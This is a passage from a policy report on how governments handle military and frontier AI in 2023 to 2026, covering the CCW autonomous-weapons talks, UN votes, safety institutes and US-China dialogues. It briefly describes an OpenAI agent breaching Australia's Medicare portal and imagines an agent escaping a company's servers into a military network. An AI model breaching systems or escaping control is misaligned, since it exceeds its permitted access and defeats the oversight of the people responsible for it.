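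Turkey had put its reservations on the record that afternoon. Its delegate said that the country would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, and that "control" did not mean constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey and Austria could therefore support the same report, although Austria wanted to turn it into a treaty.

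The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. It did not recommend negotiations. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting a few days later that the report was "a monumental result". At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

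Russia welcomed the report, but its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control. Britain and China supported a new mandate but did not ask for a treaty.

The Red Cross regarded the elements as a foundation. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep the characterisation without narrowing it. It also proposed additions for a binding instrument, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A house that becomes a lawful target because soldiers are firing from it would not qualify, and a machine might struggle to recognise when the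 house's status had changed.

### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile taken the subject to the General Assembly. The First Committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. It passed another by 161 to 3 in 2024 and a third by 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted for the first two, under Joe Biden, and against the third, under Donald Trump.

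The 2026 resolution urged the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. It passed on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for international law, and he openly supports a treaty.

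The vote showed that few other governments shared Washington and Moscow's opposition to negotiations. Some of the 163 governments in favor may not have wanted a binding treaty, because "an instrument" could also be a declaration or a set of guidelines. The sponsors had taken this ambiguity from the Geneva mandate, and it helped them win votes.

### The review conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the CCW to spend 25 days on negotiations and have a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed a draft mandate with a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold had reported in October that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations,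 and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. According to Jurist, Russia also argued at the conference that existing law already governed the technology.

Russia raised a procedural dispute before anyone could discuss these proposals. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), diplomats predicted that Moscow would object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda over observers' rights at the opening session on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference had only five days, so the dispute left less time for the mandate.

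The conference went on to discuss the mandate, and a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates then disputed its wording. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

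On Friday the parties considered a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Over the next few hours this became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the content, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

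Under the final mandate, the group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the group will draft the provisions and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties must also make that choice by consensus, so Russia and the United States can still block a protocol after two years of work on its contents.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same tally a little less strongly, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The gap between 98 and the 163 votes in New York suggests how much support depended on leaving the legal form open.

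### A step forward or a watered-down mandate

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) also presents the decision as the start of a path to an international agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, was more guarded, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceding that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

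The Red Cross regretted that governments had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including Israel, the United States and Russia.

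The Swiss can point to a real change in the group's task. In 2021 it had to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 it had to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it has to produce an instrument. The group also starts with a text that every party has accepted, which would save time if Russia and the United States changed their minds.

The critics are nevertheless closer to the truth, because neither country has agreed to anything that would stop it from building or using these weapons. Both joined the consensus in September, voted against negotiations in October and secured a mandate in November that lets them postpone the question of a treaty until 2028. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, as earlier coalitions did with landmines and cluster munitions. If they wait for the group to finish, Russia or the United States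 could still insist on turning the group's work into a set of guidelines.

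## Frontier AI goes to other offices, 2023 to 2026

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London the first governments to endorse the arms control bureau's political declaration on military AI. She also launched a US AI Safety Institute, housed in the Commerce Department, to test the most capable general-purpose models. The same day, Britain's technology ministry opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments gave frontier AI to technology ministries from the start, so arms control offices never had responsibility for it. Later agreements stated this division explicitly.

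### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, does not mention armed forces, but it describes dangers that arms control officials would recognise. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and singles out cyber security and biotechnology. It also covers failures of control, in which a model does not do what people intended.

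Technology ministries had a practical advantage. A government needs access to a model and engineers who can test it to find out whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Companies were more willing to work with a laboratory than with a negotiating delegation. Britain put its AI Safety Institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the United States put its own in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency best known for measurement.

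At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks and to protect unreleased models from theft. CCW negotiators cannot obtain such promises from companies, because only states are parties to the convention.

The institutes soon took on national security as well. In November 2024 the American institute formed a taskforce to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its founding members came from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, but not from the State Department. In February 2025 the British institute, which belongs to the technology ministry, became the AI Security Institute.

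### The UN panel and dialogue on civilian AI

The UN General Assembly has addressed civilian and military AI in separate resolutions. It had passed several on peaceful uses of AI before it took up military AI in 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Its first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

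Eight months later the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, this time excluding military rather than civilian AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain".

Negotiators tightened this wording during the summer of 2025. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel and the dialogue. In the next draft, the resolution itself would focus on non-military AI. The draft of 17 July extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue did. Scientists could still mention a relevant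 military use under a resolution that only focused on civilian AI, but a limit on their activities gives any government grounds to object when they do.

The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may assess a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The dialogue meets annually for up to two days and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. Its agenda includes secure AI systems, human oversight and help for developing countries. The United Nations scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. After that, the Assembly will consider whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

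The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, and the European Union welcomed the consensus as proof of the UN's relevance, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost it 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate as calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on its core missions, the first of which was international peace and security.

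Yet a few months earlier the United States had also voted against UN talks on military AI, which plainly concern peace and security. Arms Control Today links that vote to Donald Trump's goal of "global dominance" in AI and to technology executives' warnings that even mild international controls would hold them back. The United States objected to a UN role in both civilian and military AI.

In the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Two months later, governments disagreed over how the UN should handle it. The Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after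 divided vote* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, put the abstentions at 42, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

The draft again concerned only non-military AI. It also took positions that developing countries liked on technology transfer and "digital sovereignty". The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union thought Russia was trying to influence the coming review of the Global Digital Compact before governments had discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure. Chumakov answered that the opponents did not want to prioritise helping poorer countries.

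The vote is a poor measure of support for the panel, since the EU had welcomed the panel and still opposed the draft. The two bodies do not depend on the vote, because the 2025 resolution gives them their mandates. The full Assembly was due to vote in December. A month earlier, 171 governments had backed the First Committee's more modest dialogue on military AI, whereas supporting the Russian draft meant taking sides on several old arguments at once.

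### Defence exclusions in European law

Two European agreements make similar exceptions. One is the EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law that does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army still has duties under the Act, but a firm that builds a targeting program solely for the army does not.

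The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover "matters relating to national defence", a phrase its drafters took from the organisation's 1949 statute, which excludes defence from the Council's work. Governments also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law.

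Neither exclusion assigns military AI to an arms control forum. Governments wanted to keep their armed forces free of civilian regulators and did not promise to regulate those forces elsewhere. A targeting program not covered by the AI Act also falls outside the CCW text on autonomous weapons if an officer approves each attack.

### US-China talks move to the Treasury

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, a few days after Mallory Stewart had met her Chinese counterpart on arms control. Other officials led the AI talks, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.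 The meeting produced no joint text.

That November Biden and Xi did agree on one point, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This was a traditional arms control subject, and Stewart's bureau had been pressing it in public for months, but the leaders reached the agreement themselves, outside any disarmament forum.

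By 2026, economic officials were in charge of US-China talks on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led their delegations in talks at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, which US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as economic and trade consultations and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed at the meeting that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

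Trump and Xi approved a version of this at the White House later that week. They agreed to a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to machines that outperform people. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

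Bessent gave more detail about the plan in a speech on 10 November, which ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reproduces from Reuters. He said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The safety institutes already do this work for other governments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had set a limit in September, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

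Lonergan argues that none of this is arms control, because it restrains neither country and includes no verification or enforcement. She calls it confidence-building, which disarmament diplomats have used for decades. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An incident involving both an AI system and an army might therefore be handled through either the AI channel or the military one.

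The Treasury probably got this role more because of circumstances than because of any theory of AI security. Bessent and He were already meeting regularly on their leaders' authority, and the dispute over advanced AI chips made it hard to separate AI from trade. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI safety talks too. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved in November.

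### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel or any agreement on military AI. Trump told the summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but it is an aggregator's summary and does not describe them.

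The following day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

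The versions would apply differently if an officer released a group of drones that then picked out 30 vehicles on their own. Under the first, a person might have to take part in each of the 30 choices. Under the third, the officer's launch order would be enough, and a smaller attack might not count as a "major" operation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits systems that the first version would seem to forbid. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules on those weapons.

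If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have extended their 2024 nuclear commitment to other military decisions. That would be arms control in the ordinary sense of a rule on military conduct. But his account is the main evidence for the extension, and negotiators who had spent years on the phrase "human control" would have wanted to see the exact wording in writing.

Neither government appears to have announced which departments will staff the incident channel. Bessent has been its public face, and He Lifeng was his counterpart in September, but handling an urgent message is a different job from leading negotiations. Someone would have to judge whether the report was credible, find the company involved and decide how much to reveal. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, although one was due by November. Trump and Xi were to meet again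 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Dangers that fall between the forums

Some dangers are neither purely civilian nor purely military. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is the hardest to classify because the same failure could start in a company or an army. The Bletchley process covers it for civilian models. The CCW text covers it for autonomous weapons, but not for software with no weapon attached. If an agent escaped from a company's servers and reached a military network, the case would move from the civilian forums to the military ones, and neither group has a procedure for referring it to the other.

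Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, can also be stolen, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The Seoul commitments ask companies to guard unreleased weights, which may stop criminals or dishonest employees but is less likely to stop a foreign intelligence service. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, though export licensing would not have prevented theft. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Disarmament diplomats have long experience of keeping dangerous materials from other states, but they have no forum that covers files held by companies.

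Civilian models with military uses are the most common case. When an army buys a commercial language model to help analyse targets, the UN's scientific panel must ignore that use. The First Committee's 2024 resolution could cover it, since it applies to AI "capabilities applied in the military domain" from before design until an army retires them. A delegation might therefore argue that the model's original training is relevant, although most of that training took place before the army became a customer and the resolution excludes civilian AI. A safety institute may have tested whether the model could help with biological weapons without testing whether it confuses ambulances with military trucks.

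The Security Council does not have to respect either exclusion, but each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include the governments most reluctant to accept rules. The Council first held a meeting on AI in July 2023. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack.

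### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. As Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach involved no weapon, and the agent belonged to a private company in another country.

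Suppose Australia had wanted an international body to take up the case.

| Forum | Could it take up the breach? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | No | The agent was not part of a weapon |
| First Committee process on military AI | No | The founding resolution excludes civilian AI |
| REAIM and the US political declaration | No | They cover use by armed forces |
| UN talks on cyber security | Partly | They deal with the conduct of states, not companies |
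| UN scientific panel | Yes, as a subject for research | It cannot prescribe a remedy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, as a subject for discussion | It ends with a co-chairs' summary |
| AI safety institutes | Yes, by testing the agent | They need the company's cooperation |
| US-China incident channel | No | Australia is not a party |
| Security Council | In theory | A minor breach hardly threatens international peace |

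Of the forums that disarmament officials support, the cyber security talks come closest to covering AI agents that enter foreign government systems. Under the UN norms of 2015, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. Australia could ask what the United States does to keep American companies' agents out of such systems. It would struggle to accuse the United States of violating the norm unless American officials knew about the intrusion and the intrusion was wrongful under international law.

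On the civilian side, the institutes could do the most useful work by trying to reproduce what the agent did, find out why its safeguards failed and share findings with their counterparts abroad. But the Australian government would presumably complain most about waiting three months for the news, and better testing does not oblige a company to report an incident. National law can require companies to report incidents, so Australia had more to gain from its own legislation than from any body in the table.

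The example also shows a weakness in the US-China channel. If the agent had entered a Chinese health database, Beijing might have mistaken the breach for an American intelligence operation. A quick message from Washington could have prevented a crisis, but Washington could have sent it only if OpenAI had already reported the breach to the US government.

### Arms control offices' claims on AI

Two American initiatives suggest that arms control offices have some part in frontier AI. In the first, the Bureau of Emerging Threats claims to lead the State Department's work on AI threats to national security. The claim is genuine but covers only one department. Accounts of the September talks with China name Bessent and Greer but nobody from the bureau, so it may lead within the State Department but not for the United States as a whole.

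The second is a plan to use AI to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, signed in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by pioneering an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Thomas DiNanno mentioned the idea to senators when he described his arms control and nonproliferation bureau.

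A system of this kind might search satellite images, shipping records, equipment purchases and scientific papers for signs that a laboratory was hiding something. Part of its appeal is that this first step would need no inspectors. Confirming a suspicion is harder. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) points out that the equipment for making biological weapons also has innocent uses. Earlier efforts at control even considered restricting breweries. Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, adds that remote verification is difficult unless the other country consents.

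He gives the example of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. The suspicion concerned a nerve agent, not a biological one, but the problem is the same. Better software might have found more evidence or made analysts more confident in the same weak evidence, but someone would still have had to inspect the factory from the inside.

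Lewis was mainly criticising a different proposal, an international agreement to stop people using AI to make biological weapons. Calls for one were growing when he wrote in August 2026, just after American researchers had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria. He argues that rivals must first see the same danger and agree that it needs action, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. He also thinks that the talks must be small, that the UN is the wrong place to start, and that including companies or campaigners as equals "risks turning negotiations into seminars".

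His scepticism about large forums fits the record of the CCW, where a hundred governments could not overcome the objections of two. Other parts of his argument are weaker. He wrote that China seemed unwilling to hold serious talks on AI risks, but four weeks later it agreed to the new dialogue, though not to any limits. He also plays down the danger by treating the use of biological weapons as a few odd cases. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Deterrence may restrain a government that fears infecting its own troops, but it has less effect on a small group using a commercial model.

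Under the verification plan, arms control officials would use AI to police an existing ban. That gives them a reason to understand frontier models and probably to buy one, but no authority over how companies build or release them. Lewis would look for ways to supplement existing agreements such as the biological weapons treaty. This is the most likely way for these officials to gain influence over general-purpose AI. Governments could agree, for instance, that the treaty's duty to prevent the development of biological weapons includes testing whether models can help develop them. The institutes would then run the tests, and the disarmament delegations would negotiate what each country had to report.

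### Should arms control offices take over frontier AI?

Supporters of a transfer can point to the incident channel, which needs skills that the State Department already has. Its risk reduction center has exchanged notifications with Moscow since the Cold War and has staff on duty around the clock. Such an office can keep working while trade negotiators quarrel. Arms control lawyers would have noticed that Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen agreement permit different things. A single office responsible for both civilian and military models could follow a case that current forums would divide between them, such as an escaped agent on a military network.

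The objections to moving all of frontier AI to arms control offices are stronger. These offices cannot test frontier models and have few dealings with the companies that make them. Governments would have to rewrite mandates that deliberately exclude frontier AI to bring it into the CCW or the First Committee's present process, and Russia or the United States could block the change in the CCW. Many developing countries want access to the technology more than limits on it, and they would have reason to fear that officials trained to stop the spread of weapons would treat ordinary AI exports as proliferation.

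Lewis also suspects that China might use AI negotiations to slow the United States down. He recalls that in conventional arms talks, China used to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Arms control negotiators know this tactic better than most Treasury officials do, so his point is partly an argument for including them, though not necessarily for putting them in charge.

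Rank also matters, because Bessent can take a proposal to Trump and He Lifeng can take one to Xi, while an assistant secretary of state has to persuade several other departments before the president hears of it. Nor would a transfer make the administration less hostile to international rules, since State Department officials answer to the same president. It would be more practical to give arms control staff particular tasks, starting with running the incident channel and writing down what Trump and Xi agreed about military decisions, while the institutes continue to test the models.

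## What arms control negotiating habits gained and cost

Negotiating habits explain only part of what diplomats achieve, because a great power can stay out of any agreement it dislikes. The United States voted against the 2025 UN resolution on military AI and declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text, although it could not block either. It would probably have opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons under any voting rule. Negotiating habits had more influence on what the other governments could agree on among themselves and which uses of AI they covered.

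### Deciding by consensus

Consensus became standard in disarmament talks during the Cold War, when neither bloc would let the other outvote it on its own security. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the autonomous weapons group, has defended the CCW on the grounds that all the major military powers belong to it. The text of September 2026 partly supports his argument. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all let the same description of an autonomous weapon pass, which Austria and its allies could not have achieved with a treaty of their own.

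Critics think the drawbacks of the consensus rule are too great. Løvold called the last days of the November review conference "a masterclass" in how the rule can turn broad support for new law into something weak and non-binding. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) give an example from nuclear diplomacy in their Arms Control Today article, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all language on AI from the draft final document, and the conference still failed to reach consensus.

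Governments have taken negotiations outside the CCW before. When supporters of a landmine ban could not get one through the CCW, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate it elsewhere, and 122 of them signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, little more than a year later. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) name four ways Norway's process differed from the CCW: governments committed to the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society groups. The paper counts 111 signatories to the resulting treaty and recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons.

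The United States, Russia and China did not sign the cluster munitions treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that using them now hurts a country's reputation in a way it did not before. But members may leave such a treaty if they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might lose members faster, because many armies had learned to do without landmines but expect to rely more on autonomous drones every year.

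Consensus can also protect a strict rule. In 2011 the United States and other large producers wanted a CCW protocol prohibiting some cluster munitions and allowing others. Governments that had already joined the full ban blocked it. A coalition with its own treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise block weak guidelines in 2028, but no such treaty exists yet.

The clearest drawback of the rule is that many delegations lost wording they would have kept, namely "human control" in the 2019 report and the paragraph on production and transfer in the 2026 text. American and Russian interests explain why those two countries would not accept a treaty, but not why everyone else settled for less. Supporters of a ban could have left Geneva after the 2021 review conference, but they stayed, presumably because they hoped to bind the states that were blocking them.

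### Settling the content before the legal form

Negotiators who disagree about whether to have a treaty can often still work on what it would contain. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives a successful example in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He writes that the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so the technical work was ready when the politics changed.

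The autonomous weapons group benefited in a similar way. Delegations that opposed a treaty still helped write what it might contain. If the United States or Russia ever decides to support one, diplomats won't have to start by arguing over what an autonomous weapon is.

But opponents can take part for years without conceding anything. In 2004 and 2005 governments negotiated rules on tracing small arms under a UN mandate that left them to decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Many delegations wanted a treaty, but the group ended with a political instrument. The November 2026 mandate for "an instrument" by 2028 leaves the same question open, and a weaker, political instrument is again the easiest outcome.

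Leaving the text's legal form open also damaged its content. In den Bosch dropped the paragraph on production and trade over the choice between "shall" and "should". Drafters would normally have used "shall" in a treaty and "should" in a declaration, but nobody knew which they were writing. Some arms producers might have opposed the paragraph anyway, but the undecided form gave them another argument against it.

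### Defining a weapon by what it does

The landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A Claymore mine is therefore legal if a soldier sets it off by hand but illegal if it has a tripwire. Because the definition depends on the trigger, the drafters did not have to describe every model, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by changing the explosive.

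CCW negotiators used the same method to define autonomous weapons, so they did not need to define AI. Their definition will still apply if engineers replace today's software with something quite different.

Earlier negotiators had more trouble when they tried to measure a technology. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, recalls the League of Nations talks of 1926 and 1927 on limiting air power. Delegates argued over whether to count engine horsepower, the weight aircraft could lift or the number of air force personnel, and each preferred the measure that suited his own country. They also could not decide what to do about civilian aircraft, which an air force could convert. The talks did not produce enough agreement for the general disarmament conference the League had planned. Anyone who wants to limit AI by counting chips or models will also have trouble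 agreeing on a measure and deciding what to do about civilian technology.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design proteins in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. They also expect China to cheat while American courts enforce the rules at home. Instead of arms control, they would deny rivals advanced chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent.

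Their objection is strong against a treaty on AI in general but much weaker against rules on autonomous weapons, because a drone with a warhead is a weapon whatever else its software can do. Their own remedy, export controls, has some of the same difficulties with enforcement. They cite servers that allegedly reached forbidden buyers through false paperwork in Singapore, and Chinese entities that sought to rent restricted chips through cloud services. But a government can impose export controls without its rival's consent.

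The definition's narrow coverage was a bigger problem for the negotiators than any lack of clarity. It leaves out targeting software such as Maven and Lavender, which armies already use in wars. A commentary from the Nautilus Institute's *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* recommends rules on actions rather than capabilities. Such a rule could require staff to check a target against recent information, whichever program generated it. Armies that depend on targeting software might well have rejected this. But the parties had tied the CCW talks to autonomous weapons in 2013, partly because that treaty deals with particular weapons, so the narrow subject was not simply the result of a great power's veto.

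### Building on the law of war

Diplomats have tried to fit new weapons into the law of war since at least the Hague conference of 1899, which adopted declarations against dropping explosives from balloons and using expanding bullets. In the AI talks, governments that did not want a treaty relied on existing law, and those that did used that law as the foundation for their draft.

Christopher Ford, the former head of arms control at the State Department, makes the best case for starting with existing law. He points out that the Pentagon already reviews new weapons for legality and would redesign or refuse to deploy one that failed. He quotes its law manual's statement that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still judge that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive, and may need to monitor the weapon or set it to switch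 off after a fixed time. Prosecuting a commander who ignores these duties does not require a new treaty.

Ford also doubted that anyone could define autonomous weapons adequately or verify a ban on them. But he could imagine a binding instrument, perhaps a treaty or a Security Council resolution, that would reaffirm existing law and make every government publish detailed information about how it reviews weapons. Such an instrument would have gone further than the CCW text, which allows governments to keep their reviews secret. Ford admitted that a dictatorship could follow the procedures for show and then deploy whatever weapons it liked.

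General law may be too vague to prevent a particular failure. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. By the Iranian authorities' count, the strike killed 168 people, including over 110 children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that identified old data in the Maven system as the likely cause. The system still classified the site as a military compound, although the building had been a school for more than a decade. The law already forbids attacks on schools that are not military targets and requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how old the data may be or how long an officer must spend checking it.

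Landmines raised the same problem. Armies already had to distinguish civilians from soldiers when using mines, but farmers and children continued to step on them long after wars had ended. Governments banned mines because the general rule had not protected people well enough. Supporters of an AI treaty want specific rules for the same reason, and the limits on targets, area and duration in the 2026 text are a start.

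Governments that want to keep their options open find it convenient to say that existing law is enough, so their preference for that position is poor evidence of professional habit. The neglect of human rights law is better evidence, because great-power opposition alone does not explain it. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so its officials approached the subject in those terms and said little about police use of the same technology.

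### Notifications, hotlines and other voluntary measures

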